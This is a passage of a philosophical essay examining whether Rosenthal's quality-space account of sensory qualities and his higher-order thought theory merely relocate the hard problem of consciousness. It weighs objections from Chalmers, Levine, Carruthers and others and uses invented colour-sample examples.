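# The charge that role-based theories of sensory qualities move the hard problem to higher-order awareness

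## Mental qualities, higher-order awareness and the hard problem

Mental qualities are the properties of perceptual states by which a creature tells stimuli apart. A ripe tomato produces a visual state with one such property, called "mental red" to distinguish it from the red of the tomato's skin. Many philosophers hold that mental qualities are conscious by nature, so that an unfelt mental red would be a contradiction. David Rosenthal, a philosopher at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York, disagrees. He thinks a theory of the mind must explain both what makes a quality the quality it is and what makes the state that has it conscious. He explains the first by the quality's role in telling stimuli apart and the second by a separate awareness of being in the state. His critics object that this only moves the mystery of experience to the second explanation.

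### The hard problem

The mystery is usually described in Thomas Nagel's terms. He wrote in 1974 that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is "something it is like for the organism" to be that organism. For example, there is something it is like to smell coffee, but presumably nothing it is like to be a table. "What it is like" has since become the standard phrase for how an experience feels to the one who has it.

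David Chalmers gave the name "hard problem" to the question of why experience accompanies physical or functional processes at all. Suppose scientists could explain everything a person does with colour, including how the eye and visual cortex sort wavelengths, guide the hand to ripe fruit and bring out the word "red". It would still seem an open question why any of this comes with a felt redness. Joseph Levine had already described a closely related difficulty as an explanatory gap, because the physical and functional facts do not make it intelligible why an experience feels as it does. Levine's gap is in our understanding, so it can remain even for someone convinced that pain is a process in the brain.

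Part of the trouble is that felt qualities seem to resist description. When asked what they are, Ned Block has borrowed Louis Armstrong's answer to a question about jazz, that anyone who has to ask will never know. In *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, Rosenthal (2025) traces this impression to considering qualities one at a time. We can say little about orange on its own, but a good deal about where it lies between red and yellow. He proposes to describe every mental quality through such relations, and to find the relations without relying on introspection.

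### From discriminations to qualities

He uses a quality space, which orders the stimuli a creature can tell apart and also orders the mental qualities that let it do so. To build one, an experimenter presents pairs of colour patches, records which pairs the creature can tell apart, and narrows the physical difference until she reaches a just noticeable difference, or JND. Two stimuli are one JND apart, for one creature at one time, if the creature can tell them apart but would take them to be the same if they were physically any closer. In practice, the creature counts as discriminating two patches if it marks them as different on a chosen share of trials, sometimes half and sometimes more. The mark may be a spoken judgement, an animal's trained response, or a forced guess from someone who claims to have seen nothing.

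The experimenter works outward from the first patch one JND at a time, varying hue, saturation and brightness. She reaches the edge of the space when a further change gives a stimulus that the creature cannot perceive at all. The resulting map of stimuli also provides a map of the creature's mental qualities. A creature can tell two stimuli apart only if they put it into different states, and Rosenthal (2023), in *Qualities and Consciousness*, identifies the mental qualities with the properties in which those states differ. Each quality has the place that corresponds to its stimulus, and is whatever property of the creature's states enables the creature to tell that stimulus from its nearest discriminable neighbours. Mental qualities are in this sense role-individuated, meaning that what they do makes them the properties they are.

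A small invented case shows how the counting goes. Take nine samples of coloured light, numbered 1 to 9 and running from orange towards yellow, each one JND from the next. The distance between two samples is the number of JND steps from one to the other:

d(i, j) = |i − j|

Samples 2 and 5 lie three steps apart, and samples 5 and 9 lie four steps apart. So sample 5 is more like sample 2 than like sample 9, and the corresponding mental qualities, q1 to q9, have the same order and distances. Physical differences do not affect these distances. Sample 5 would still be closer to sample 2 in the quality space if samples 2 and 5 differed by 12 nanometres in wavelength and samples 5 and 9 by only 8. But q5 is the quality it is because it lets the creature tell sample 5 from its neighbours, samples 4 and 6, rather than because of its distance from q2 or q9.

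A second observer with duller colour vision might need two of these steps to notice any difference. She could tell 1 from 3, 3 from 5 and so on up the row, which would give her five places where the first observer has nine. Rosenthal accepts that people who differ in their powers of discrimination therefore differ somewhat in the mental qualities they can have. The second observer cannot tell sample 2 from either 1 or 3, although she can tell 1 from 3, so sample 2 belongs with both. To allow for this, Rosenthal adapts a device of Andrew Lee's and represents qualities by very small regions that may overlap, rather than by points. The construction is an account of what fixes the qualities in principle. Rosenthal concedes that nobody would map a whole sense this way, since testing one JND after another would take far too long.

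The role-based account bears on the old puzzle of whether two people's colour qualities could be systematically swapped without anyone ever being able to find out. If a quality is what it is because of its place among discriminations, a swap that changes those places will show up in behaviour. Rosenthal argues that only a symmetrical space could hide a swap, and that no known sense has one. He adds that in a symmetrical space the creature could not even tell stimuli on one side from those on the other. This seems doubtful, because flipping the row of nine about sample 5, so that 1 changes places with 9 and 2 with 8, preserves every distance, yet the creature easily tells 1 from 9. His case against undetectable swaps should rest instead on the asymmetry of the spaces that creatures actually have.

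### Why discrimination comes before similarity

Other philosophers who use quality spaces, such as Austen Clark, start from judgments of similarity, for example, that one sample is more like a second than like a third. Multidimensional scaling, a statistical technique, can turn a set of these judgments into a map in a practical amount of time. Rosenthal accepts that the maps are useful but denies that they can serve as a foundation, mainly because an experimenter can make sure she shows the same stimulus twice but can't know that it produced the same mental quality both times. If the experimenter wants to check people's reports about their qualities, her only independent evidence is what they can discriminate.

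People are also worse at judging their own states than at judging objects. Rosenthal cites colour-matching experiments in which participants were slower and less accurate when matching how colours appeared to them than when matching the colours of the objects. People struggle to judge similarity, too, beyond the easy cases. Orange is plainly more like red than like green, but it is hard to know even how to think about whether red is more like turquoise or forest green. Tests of discrimination avoid this difficulty, and experimenters can use them with animals that make no reports.

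Holger Lyre objects that JNDs give only pairwise results, which cannot put experiences in order. As a point about construction, this seems mistaken, since overlapping pairs form a chain, and the chain of nine samples is an order. Clark raises a more serious objection. The distances between JND stimuli vary, so three steps in one part of the space may not equal three steps in another. Rosenthal answers that this variation is small compared with the imprecision of any rival measure, and that the number of JNDs is the only measure of similarity. The second claim will satisfy only those who already agree that discrimination comes first.

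Nothing in the construction refers to consciousness, and Rosenthal holds that mental qualities often occur without it. People guess the colours of patches with more than 80 per cent accuracy even when a second stimulus (a mask) keeps them from consciously seeing the patches, and the unseen colours affect their later responses. Rosenthal argues that if a non-mental process could produce these effects, it could produce the same effects in conscious perception, and conscious qualities would have no role there. He finds that consequence unacceptable. Those who deny that unconscious perception occurs reject the argument's starting premise.

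### Awareness of being in a state

If a quality can occur unfelt, something else must make the state that has it conscious. To identify it, Rosenthal starts from the everyday observation that nobody would call a pain conscious if the person who had it were in no way aware of being in pain. The transitivity principle generalises this by holding that a mental state is conscious only if one is suitably aware of oneself as being in it. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, treat the principle as a pre-theoretical statement of what a theory of consciousness has to explain.

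The principle can look circular, since being aware of a state sounds like being conscious of it. Weisberg and Rosenthal answer by separating two uses of "conscious". A person is conscious *of* something when she perceives it or thinks of it in a suitable way, and she can do that unconsciously, as when a subliminal image affects her. The word also applies to mental states, which are simply conscious or not. They explain what makes a state conscious in terms of a person's being conscious of something, and they explain that in terms of mental representation, which they take not to require consciousness.

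Fred Dretske challenged the principle with an example in which someone looks carefully at two arrays of spots that differ in a single spot, sees every spot consciously, and fails to notice that the arrays differ. He concluded that she has a conscious experience of the extra spot without being aware of having it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2001) credits Rosenthal, among others, with the reply that she may well be aware of seeing that spot while unaware that it is what distinguishes the two arrays. This reply seems right, and it blocks the counterexample, but it gives no positive reason to believe that she has this awareness.

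Higher-order theories take their name from the awareness that the principle requires. Seeing red is a first-order state, which is about the world or the body. A state that represents oneself as being in some mental state is a higher-order awareness. David Armstrong thought of this awareness as a kind of inner perception. Rosenthal thinks of it as a higher-order thought, or HOT, with the form "I am in mental state M". He and Weisberg point out that inner perception would have no sense organ. They also point out that perceiving usually involves sensory qualities, and that there is no good reason to believe in a second layer of qualities through which people perceive the first.

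A higher-order thought (HOT) must meet three conditions to make a mental state conscious. First, it must be assertive, the kind of thought a person would express by reporting that she is in the state. Merely wondering whether one is jealous does not count. Second, the thought must be about oneself. However directly I know of your pain, my knowing does not make your pain conscious. Third, the thought must seem unmediated to the person who has it. If a friend I trust tells me that I am jealous, I become aware of my jealousy through her testimony, but the jealousy may remain unconscious.

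Because that last condition includes the word "seem", Rosenthal rules out only inferences of which the person is aware. Suppose I unconsciously notice the spring in my step and infer from it, without being aware of inferring anything, that I am cheerful. On his view, my cheerfulness is then conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a defender of HOTs could drop this part of the view and keep the rest.

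HOTs are usually unconscious, as the theory requires. If a thought had to be conscious to make a state conscious, it would require a third-order thought directed at it, then a fourth, without end. Rosenthal avoids this regress by denying that a HOT has to be conscious to make one aware of its target. Occasionally a third-order thought does make a HOT conscious, which is how he explains introspection, the deliberate attention people sometimes pay to their own minds. In ordinary experience there is only the state and an unnoticed thought about it, so nobody can confirm the theory by looking inward and finding the thoughts. Rosenthal posits them to explain why some states are conscious and others are not, and the case for them depends on how good that explanation is.

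### Two theories for two questions

When light from sample 5 in the row of nine reaches the creature's eye, it produces a visual state with quality q5. According to quality-space theory, the quality is q5 because this is the property that separates sample 5 from samples 4 and 6. The theory does not determine whether the state is conscious, which it is if the creature has a suitable HOT. Without one, the creature may still guess the colour correctly or sort the sample into the right pile, but there is nothing it is like for it to see the colour.

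Rosenthal connects the two theories through the content of the HOT, which he says represents a quality by its relative location in the quality space, much as people describe a colour by comparing it with others. The thought can be less specific than the quality it represents. In an experiment by Diana Raffman, participants judged neighbouring colour patches to be the same, but when they adjusted a disk to match them, their settings roughly followed the patches' wavelengths. Rosenthal takes this to mean that their visual states differed in quality in ways they were not aware of.

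Weisberg and Rosenthal call the strategy "divide and conquer". One theory explains sensory qualities in terms of discrimination, and the other explains why they are conscious in terms of higher-order representation. They explain representation by its functional role, so that neither stage relies on unexplained experience. They claim that this dissolves the hard problem.

In *Sensory Quality and the Relocation Story* (Rosenthal, 1999), "the relocation story" is Rosenthal's name for the early modern transfer of colours and sounds from objects into the mind. It has nothing to do with moving the hard problem to higher-order awareness. Galileo held that the universe is written in mathematical language, and colours as they appear to us did not seem to fit that description, so many thinkers concluded that they must be mental. Rosenthal regards the transfer as a mistake. We ordinarily take a tomato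 to be red in the dark, when its colour appears to nobody, and physics can describe a colour that can exist without appearing to anyone.

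## The charge that the hard problem has only been moved

Rosenthal explains mental qualities by their role in perceptual discrimination, and he explains how a person becomes aware of having them by a kind of internal access. Chalmers thinks that explanations of both kinds leave something out. In a 1995 passage reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness*, he lists perceptual discrimination and internal access among the functions that science can hope to explain, and says that the hard problem may remain even after all of these functions have been explained. The passage concerns functional explanation in general and does not mention Rosenthal, but a reader who agrees with it will think that Rosenthal has explained two functions and has yet to say why they come with experience.

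### The argument in steps

Against Rosenthal in particular, the charge runs as follows:

1. A role-individuated quality, such as mental red, can occur when there is nothing it is like to have it.
2. When there is something it is like to have it, the only difference that matters is that the person also has a suitable HOT about the state.
3. A HOT is a representation, usually an unconscious one, and representing something does not in general make it felt.
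4. So anyone who holds that this representation makes the difference between an unfelt quality and a felt one owes an account of why it does.
5. To ask why having this representation comes with experience is to ask why a functional process comes with experience, and that is the hard problem.

Rosenthal accepts the first two steps, which restate his theory. He can also accept the third as a general remark, since he puts special conditions on HOTs. But a woman's thought that she is left-handed can be assertive, about herself and seemingly unmediated without making being left-handed feel like anything. (Critics usually make the point with a rock, which does not become conscious when someone thinks about it.) So if a HOT is special, it must be because it represents the thinker as being in a mental state. Yet by the first step that state can occur unfelt, and the thought about it is usually unfelt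 too. It is not obvious why the state and the thought together should produce an experience.

The fifth step is the most open to objection because it treats experience as something additional that comes with the HOT. Rosenthal holds that having an experience simply consists in being aware of oneself in the right way. If he is right, experience is not something additional, and the first four steps could be true without the hard problem returning.

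None of these steps disputes Rosenthal's account of what makes a sensory quality the quality it is. Some critics do dispute it, because they hold that an account of roles leaves out the quality itself. On their view, his theory is already mistaken before it addresses awareness. This objection claims more than the charge does, and Rosenthal has a fuller reply to it.

### Whether roles leave out the quality

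Rosenthal describes each quality by its relations to others, and the familiar intuition is that such descriptions miss what matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone blind from birth. We can tell her that red is more like purple than like green, but this seems to leave out the redness itself.

In *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, Levine says that intuitions of this kind reveal an explanatory gap but don't rule out that felt redness is a physical or functional property. He thinks it had better be one, because otherwise it is hard to see how it could help cause behaviour and beliefs.

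Levine traces the gap to how we identify felt redness. We identify water by what it does (for example, it is liquid at room temperature), so we learn what water is by discovering what does these things. Felt redness seems to have no such separate description, and we identify it by how it feels. It also has causes and effects, which a functional theory can explain, but Levine concludes that our concept of felt redness includes more than its causal role.

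Levine does not discuss Rosenthal in that essay, but Rosenthal offers the kind of description that Levine says we lack. On Rosenthal's account, mental red is whatever property lets a creature tell a red stimulus from its nearest neighbours. Levine could accept that this description always picks out the right property, but he would still deny that it explains why the property feels as it does.

The disagreement is sharper in the case of Mary, Frank Jackson's invented scientist. Mary has learned all the physical information about colour vision inside a black-and-white room, and then sees something red for the first time. Jackson concludes that she learns a fact that physicalism leaves out. Levine answers that she may only have gained a new way of knowing a fact she already knew.

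Rosenthal also faces the technical problem of explaining how Mary's JNDs can give her new red a place in her quality space. The only other colours she has seen are black, white and greys, and the red is far more than one JND from any of them. She could still tell it from grey if it were a good deal closer. Rosenthal answers that a path of stimuli runs from grey to the red, each slightly more saturated than the last. Mary has never seen the colours in between, but her visual system would let her tell some of them apart, and these potential JNDs fix the place of the red.

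Jacob Martin put a harder version to Rosenthal. Suppose a second woman leaves a similar room and sees a green that is exactly as many steps from grey as Mary's red. Counting steps from grey cannot distinguish the two qualities, though what it is like to see red surely differs from what it is like to see green. Rosenthal replies that potential JNDs also connect each colour to others the women have not seen. Different series of JNDs connect the red and the green to those colours, so the two have different places in the quality space.

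This distinguishes red from green but does less to answer the original objection. The routes depend on facts about stimuli and brains, so Mary could have worked them all out in her room, and it still seems that she would not have known what red looked like. Rosenthal can say that she lacked awareness of herself as being in a state with that quality. But then that awareness, rather than the quality space, explains what she gained.

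Other critics object to the role-based notion itself. Marvan (2024), in *The Brain-Based Argument for Unconscious Sensory Qualities*, accepts that qualities can occur unconsciously but doubts that Rosenthal's "relational and structural unconscious entities" should be called qualities, since they have little in common with what we ordinarily mean by the word. Byrne, in *Rosenthal on Mental Qualities*, denies that mental qualities as Rosenthal conceives of them exist.

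### Inverted spectra

If roles leave out the quality, two people could presumably have the same pattern of discriminations but different qualities. We can test this with the row of nine coloured lights, which runs from orange to yellow. Suppose that samples 1 to 9 produce the qualities q1 to q9 in Ana and the same qualities in reverse order in Ben, so that sample 1 gives him q9. Reversing the order preserves every distance, so both can tell the same pairs apart, and both learned to call the low-numbered samples "orange". No test that used only these nine lights would reveal the swap.

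Any single row of JND steps can be flipped in this way, because every step counts as one. To detect the flip in Ben, an experimenter needs another dimension in which the two ends of the row differ, and saturation might provide it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana can tell apart 12 steps between sample 1 and grey but only 4 between sample 9 and grey. Her q1 is then 12 steps from grey and her q9 is 4. If sample 1 gives Ben q9, and q9 keeps its place in the space, he will find only 4 steps between sample 1 and grey where Ana finds 12, a difference the experimenter can measure.

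A swap of qualities would go undetected only if their ordering were symmetrical, so much of the argument depends on Rosenthal's claim that no known sense has a symmetrical quality space. He asserts this in *Qualities and Consciousness* without examining each sense. The claim is plausible for human colour vision, where hue, saturation and brightness all vary. He concludes from it that undetectable inversion is inconceivable, not just that it doesn't occur.

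That conclusion is too strong if it rests on known senses alone. A creature that saw only shades of grey would have a single row of qualities from dark to light, and a row of JND steps is the same in both directions. Mary's experience before her release was like this. Rosenthal can point to the potential JNDs that her visual system already supported, but he could not do so for a creature with no capacity for hue. An account of what qualities are should cover such a creature even if none exists.

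Rosenthal could give a better reply. If roles fix qualities, then the property Ben's state has when he sees sample 1 is q1, because it does for him what q1 does for Ana. On this reading, the swap was never possible, even with a perfectly symmetrical row. A critic will object that this settles only which property is called "q1", not whether sample 1 feels the same to Ana and Ben.

She might also challenge the assumption that a feel comes with a fixed place in the space. Perhaps sample 1 feels to Ben as sample 9 feels to Ana, but he can still distinguish 12 steps between sample 1 and grey. The unevenness of the space would not reveal such a swap. But the case is hard to imagine in detail. As the light fades to grey, Ben must have 12 distinguishable experiences where Ana, starting from the same feel, has 4, and it is unclear what Ben's extra experiences would be like. Structure seems to constrain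 feel more tightly than a quick description of swapped colours suggests, and Rosenthal has the stronger argument on this point.

Rosenthal's advantage ends when the critic asks about absent qualities instead of inverted ones. The usual arguments against functional theories appeal to both, claiming that someone with the same functional organisation might have different felt qualities or none. An observer who felt nothing could preserve every distance in the space, however uneven it was. Rosenthal thinks something close to this happens whenever people perceive colours unconsciously. So even if a quality's place in the space determines how it feels when it is felt, it does not determine whether it is felt, which Rosenthal explains by awareness.

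### Why awareness should bring feeling

The question at the centre of the charge comes from Carruthers, who himself defends a higher-order theory. In *Dispositionalist higher-order thought theory (2)*, he puts it first to theories of inner perception, or inner sense, such as Armstrong's. A defender of inner sense can say that perceptual states are conscious when, and only when, an internal scanner detects them. Carruthers asks why such states should "be like anything to undergo". The rule might sort conscious states from unconscious ones perfectly without answering that question.

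Inner-sense theorists can naturally reply that inner sense may give experience a subjective aspect in the same way that sight gives the world one. How things look depends on what the eyes are sensitive to. Carruthers objects that if inner perception worked as sight does, someone who attended closely to her experience of a red rose should notice features of the experience itself, in addition to the redness of the rose. But she finds only the redness, however hard she concentrates. He adds that an inner scanner would have to work by detecting events in the brain, so its own sensitivities should affect the result and leave some trace for her to notice.

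Rosenthal avoids this difficulty because he does not think we perceive our mental states. Carruthers still puts a version of the same question to him, asking why an unconscious perceptual state should suddenly acquire a feel when it causes a belief that one is in that state. Knowing without inference that an experience is occurring does not seem like something that could give the experience a feel.

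Carruthers also asks what makes seeing red feel different from seeing green. The thought that one is seeing red and the thought that one is seeing green seem to differ only because they are about different states, and those states already differed when they were unconscious. Rosenthal can reply that a HOT represents a quality by its place in the quality space, so the two thoughts differ in their own right. This reply explains how one felt experience differs from another, but not why either is felt.

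Carruthers reports an indirect argument that Rosenthal offered in 1998. Most wines taste much alike to a beginner, but as she learns to classify what she tastes, the tastes become richer and more varied. Rosenthal argued that if new concepts of one's experiences can change what the experiences are like, it is reasonable to suppose that higher-order thoughts are responsible for their being like anything at all. Carruthers replies that a reason to think that something causes felt qualities does not explain what felt qualities are. This reply seems right, and it would apply to any correlation between higher-order thoughts and experience, however close.

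His other reply is weaker. He says the learner acquires concepts of the wine, such as "smooth" or "fruity", rather than of her own experiences, and that the new concepts change her first-order perception. But someone who learns to judge that a wine is smooth will usually also learn to think of it as tasting smooth to her, so the example does not show which concept is responsible for the change.

Carruthers thinks his question can be answered. He holds that what a state represents depends partly on what other systems in the mind can do with it. On his view, once a perceptual state that represents red is available to a system that can distinguish being from seeming, the state also represents *seeming* red, even if the system forms no thought about it. Carruthers thinks this double content fully explains subjective feel, and that Rosenthal could adopt this explanation too. But a critic can repeat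 the third step of the argument and ask why, even if a state represents that something seems red, being in that state feels like anything.

J. Christopher Maloney, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, comes closer to making the charge outright. In *What It Is Like To Perceive* (2018), he devotes the chapter "Higher Order Theory" to Rosenthal's view that a perceptual state has its felt character because a higher-order state represents it. Maloney says that it "remains mysterious how and why" a higher-order state could determine felt character at all, which is almost an explicit statement of the argument's awareness step.

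But Maloney does not accept the rest of Rosenthal's theory. He thinks that unconscious perception is doubtful and that failures of memory can explain the supposed cases of it. Presumably, on his view, people who deny having seen a masked colour saw it consciously and then forgot it. In *What It Is Like To Perceive*, he holds that conscious perception is direct acquaintance with what is there. Someone who agrees with him will reject the first step of the numbered argument, and so will not need a second theory to explain how unfelt qualities become felt. The charge is most troubling for people who find unconscious qualities credible and want to know how they become conscious.

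Like Chalmers's passage, Levine's essay on what functional theories leave out supplies a premise for the charge but does not direct it at Rosenthal. Levine takes on higher-order theories directly elsewhere, including in *Purple Haze*. His more recent *Cognitive Phenomenology* bears on the awareness step. It distinguishes subjectivity, the fact that there is something it is like for a person to be in a state, from what exactly it is like. He says higher-order theories are mainly theories of subjectivity. They explain it by a form of access, as do theories on which a state is conscious if it is available for reasoning or report.

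Levine tests this explanation by comparing sensations with thoughts. A HOT can be about someone's thought that it is a beautiful day or about her seeing the blue of the sky. By Rosenthal's standard, there should be something it is like to be in either state. Yet the blue seems present to her in a way that the content of the thought does not. Rosenthal could point out that only the visual state has a place in a quality space. Levine answers that Rosenthal does not require such a place for there to be something it is like to be in a state, and so has no principled reason to reserve felt character for states that have one.

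Rosenthal could reasonably accept that felt character is not confined to sensations, and say that seeing and thinking feel different because the HOTs represent different kinds of state. This would not answer Levine's deeper complaint. He thinks the blue is presented *to* the person, and that neither form of access explains how this differs from her merely representing it. He responds by positing a basic relation of acquaintance between people and what they experience, a commitment Rosenthal wants to avoid.

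### Thin qualities and thick ones

How much the appeal to higher-order awareness has to explain depends on what an unconscious quality is like before anyone is aware of it. An unconscious mental red is thin if it is only a property by which a creature tells stimuli apart. Nothing in the first-order state then resembles what it is like to see red, so awareness has to supply that character. The unconscious red is thick if it already has some of the character we know from seeing red. Awareness then has less to add, but only because the first-order state already contains the character that needed explaining.

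The word "thin" appeared earlier in Rosenthal's exchange with Ned Block. Gottlieb (2018) quotes Rosenthal saying in 2002 that he and Block might even agree to call states conscious, "in a special sense", if they exhibit "only thin phenomenality". This concession is only about the use of the word "conscious" and does not commit Rosenthal to the view that there is something it is like to be in such a state.

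Block's position is one way of taking qualities to be thick. The blog post *phenomenally hot* contrasts modest higher-order theories with ambitious ones. A modest theory explains only what it is for a person to be conscious of being in a state. Its defender can agree with Block that a sensation may have a felt character even when the person is not conscious of having it. An ambitious theory, such as Rosenthal's, is meant to explain the felt character too. The charge does not count against a modest theory, since its defender never claimed that awareness produces feeling. But a modest theory leaves the hard problem entirely to whoever explains the first-order state.

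Marvan tries to give a thick account of qualities without saying they are felt. He thinks an unconscious quality can be literally the same as a conscious one, and that what an experience is like is just the sum of its qualitative character and its being conscious. On his view, a separate process, with no qualities of its own, makes the finished quality available to the person.

Some of his evidence comes from smell. An unpleasant odour reduces the rate and volume of sniffing within about 150 milliseconds, whether or not the person consciously smells it. If conscious and unconscious smelling have the same effects, he argues, the simplest explanation is that they involve the same quality. He admits that unconscious qualities probably do not guide behaviour as fully as conscious ones, which limits the argument.

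Marvan relies more on evidence from the brain, where an area in the fusiform gyrus responds selectively to faces. Some patients with damage to the parietal cortex can see a face on their left when it appears alone, but lose awareness of it when an identical face also appears on their right. The unseen face still strongly activates the fusiform area. Experiments with masked faces found similar effects in healthy people, though unconscious responses are typically somewhat weaker than conscious ones. Since conscious perception of a face has a qualitative character, and much the same brain activity occurs without consciousness, Marvan concludes that the unconscious perception has that character too.

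This is good evidence that conscious and unconscious perception share a first-order state. Rosenthal also expects this, so it does not favour thick qualities over thin ones. To decide between them, Marvan needs activity in the specialised area to be enough for the qualitative character. He accepts that parietal areas also take part in conscious vision, but argues that they cannot supply its qualities, because they respond less specifically and are also involved in touch and emotion. However, a factor can be essential without being specific. A projector needs its lamp to show any picture, though the lamp is the same for every slide. The parietal contribution might likewise be needed for any qualitative character at all, even if it does not affect which one occurs.

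Marvan also faces a question about what he means by "qualitative". If an unconscious red counts as qualitative only because of the discriminations it allows, it is thin after all. If it has some further character that we recognise when we see red, then someone must explain how activity in the visual cortex comes to have that character, which is the hard problem again at the first level. Some philosophers accept this and treat qualities as basic properties of the world. Rosenthal cannot, because he introduced the role-based account to avoid qualities that nobody can explain.

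He therefore has to take qualities to be thin. He calls them genuinely qualitative, but by his own account there is nothing it is like to have them unconsciously, and a HOT has no sensory quality of its own. The two together could still amount to an experience, just as two musical notes can form a minor third although neither is one alone. But anyone who knows the pitches can work out the interval, whereas nobody can yet work out from a thin quality and a thought about it that there will be something it is like to see red. Critics conclude from this that a feel still has to be added. Rosenthal denies that anything needs to be added, since he holds that for a state to be felt is simply for it to appear to someone that she is in it.

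## The reply that experience is how one's own mind appears to one

Rosenthal's reply starts from the word "for" in Nagel's claim that there is something it is like *for* the organism. Weisberg and Rosenthal think the best explanation of that "for" is that the organism is aware of the states it is in. On their view, to describe what an experience is like for someone is to describe how her mind appears to her.

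### From Nagel's phrase to higher-order thoughts

Applied to mental red, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. There is something it is like for a person to have mental red if and only if it appears to her that she is in a state with that quality.
2. For this to appear to her is for her to be aware of herself, in a way that seems unmediated to her, as being in such a state.
3. A suitable HOT makes her aware of herself in this way.
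4. So when she has the HOT, there is something it is like for her to have mental red, and nothing further has to happen.

The reply depends mostly on its first step, which Rosenthal offers as an identification rather than as a law by which awareness produces experience. When someone consciously sees a tomato, her visual state is "lighted up", as he puts it. He holds that this consists in its seeming to her that she is seeing the tomato. So when critics ask why becoming aware of an unfelt quality should make it felt, he thinks they are looking for a process that does not exist.

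When Ana consciously sees sample 5 in the row of nine coloured lights, the quality q5 explains what she can do with the light, and her higher-order thought explains how seeing it appears to her. Rosenthal would say this fully describes her experience.

Nagel doubted that it makes sense to ask what an experience is really like, as opposed to how it appears to the person who has it. In an encyclopedia entry published in 2026, Rosenthal answers that consciousness has an appearance and a reality like anything else. The reality is the higher-order state, and the appearance is the content of that state, meaning how it represents the person's mind to her. Introspection reveals the content but not the machinery. (One consequence, which many critics find unacceptable, is that the appearance could occur without the state it represents, as with an empty HOT.)

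Rosenthal's case for an identification of this kind draws on his complaint that philosophers who follow Nagel explain consciousness only in terms of subjectivity, perspectives and points of view, which are too close to consciousness to explain it. He compares this to the problem W. V. Quine found in discussions of analytic truth, where each term in a small family could be explained only by the others. To escape the circle, an account of consciousness has to appeal to mental states that are not themselves conscious. This is a good reason to want an account like Rosenthal's, though other accounts could meet the same requirement.

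Ernest Sosa and Ned Block accept that people are aware of their experiences but deny that this awareness is separate from the experiences themselves. They compare it to smiling a smile, where there is only the smile. Rosenthal objects that if some mental states are conscious and others are not, the conscious ones must have something the others lack, and this further factor must be the awareness. His objection is a problem for anyone who accepts that the same quality can occur unconsciously. But Block thinks a quality never occurs without being felt, so he would see no contrast to explain.

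A critic is likely to focus on the word "appears", which can have a thinner or a richer meaning. In the thinner sense, a proof appears to a student to have a gap if she is merely inclined to think it has one. In the richer sense, a straight stick in water appears bent to her when she has a visual experience. If the reply uses the thinner sense throughout, a HOT plainly supplies an appearance, but the first step becomes much less obvious. If it uses the richer sense, the first step sounds right, but the critic will doubt that a thought is enough to supply the appearance.

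Rosenthal can answer that the richer kind of appearance is not basic. When the stick looks bent, the student is in a visual state with certain qualities, and she is aware of herself as being in it. He sees nothing further that the word "appears" could refer to. This reply is consistent, but it relies on the account of visual experience that the critic disputes. Rosenthal thinks the critic's intuition relies on a theory too. He observes that anyone who knows a philosopher's theory of consciousness can predict which intuitions she will report. That seems broadly true, and it means that Rosenthal has to support the identification by showing what it explains.

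### Whether the phrase involves self-awareness

Daniel Stoljar disputes the reading of Nagel that the argument starts from. In *The Semantics of 'What It's Like' and the Nature of Consciousness* (2016), he argues that talk of what something is like is talk of how it makes someone feel. On his analysis, a state is conscious in Nagel's sense if and only if it is part of the state's nature that the person feels some way in virtue of being in it. The analysis does not mention awareness of one's own states, and the "for" that Nagel stressed does not matter to it.

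Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that they offered the transitivity principle only as the most credible interpretation of what Nagel meant, not as something his words entail. They also think Stoljar's analysis fails to separate conscious states from unconscious ones. Unconscious anxiety can alter someone's mood and behaviour because it is anxiety, and so make her feel a certain way, although there is nothing it is like for her to be in that state. To exclude this case, Stoljar would have to add that she is aware of how she feels, which would reintroduce the transitivity principle.

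The anxiety case is less damaging than Weisberg and Rosenthal suggest. If the anxiety makes her irritable and she feels irritable, Stoljar can reply that the anxiety only causes this feeling, while his analysis requires the feeling to be part of the state's nature. If she feels nothing, his analysis already counts the anxiety as unconscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal would need a case in which someone feels anxious, in the ordinary sense of "feels", without being at all aware of it, and their own view makes such a case hard to describe.

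Their more modest point still holds, since Nagel's phrase is at least compatible with their reading. Charles Siewert has raised a related doubt about the transitivity principle, which is that people mostly use "aware of" for objects in the world rather than for their own experiences. Weisberg and Rosenthal answer that what matters is how people ordinarily tell conscious seeing from unconscious seeing, not how often they use a phrase. They think people draw this distinction by asking whether the person is aware of seeing. This is a fair answer to Siewert, but ordinary language does not seem to settle whether that awareness is all there is to what seeing is like.

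### How a thought can specify a shade

If the identification is correct, HOTs must be able to represent the difference between one shade of orange and a slightly yellower one. William Lycan, who thinks of higher-order awareness as a kind of inner perception, doubts that thoughts can do this, because people experience many more shades than they have concepts for. Weisberg and Rosenthal answer that comparative concepts such as "lighter than" greatly extend what a person can think. Ana may have no separate concept for most of the nine samples, but with a concept of sample 1 and a concept of being one step yellower, she could in principle think of them all. For example, she could think of sample 5 as four steps yellower than sample 1.

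Ana's HOT can represent q5 by its relative place without her counting steps or putting the comparison into words. Rosenthal thinks this fits the way people describe experiences, by comparing a colour with others in front of them or with the colours familiar objects would appear to have. Someone might say that sample 5 looks a little paler than the skin of a ripe apricot.

Rosenthal finds further support in how people compare very similar hues. They may be unable to tell two such hues apart when they see them one after the other, yet they can easily do so when the hues are side by side. He takes this to show that people become aware of their mental qualities by comparing them. Awareness of a quality is less specific when there is nothing to compare it to.

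This evidence fits his account, but a simpler explanation is that by the time someone sees the second hue, she may no longer remember the first in enough detail. The side-by-side advantage might also arise in the visual system before awareness. Rosenthal accepts that some comparative effects do. Two identical red squares look different when surrounded by different colours, and he thinks this difference very probably arises before awareness, perhaps largely in the retina. Forced guesses would help decide between these explanations. If people who cannot consciously tell successive hues apart can still guess correctly which is yellower, their visual states preserved the difference and only their awareness was coarse.

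Carruthers rejects the comparative account of what experiences are like. He says that people know what a sensation of red is like by simply recognising it when it occurs, not by knowing that it resembles something else. This fits, for example, a smell that someone knows at once but could not compare to any other. Rosenthal could reply that recognising a smell is still a way of telling it from other smells, even if the person cannot list the differences. She would then be making the comparison implicitly, through what she can distinguish, without being aware of it. But Rosenthal's theory requires a higher-order thought to represent the quality by its place relative to other qualities, and a capacity to recognise something need not involve any such representation.

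### Learning to taste

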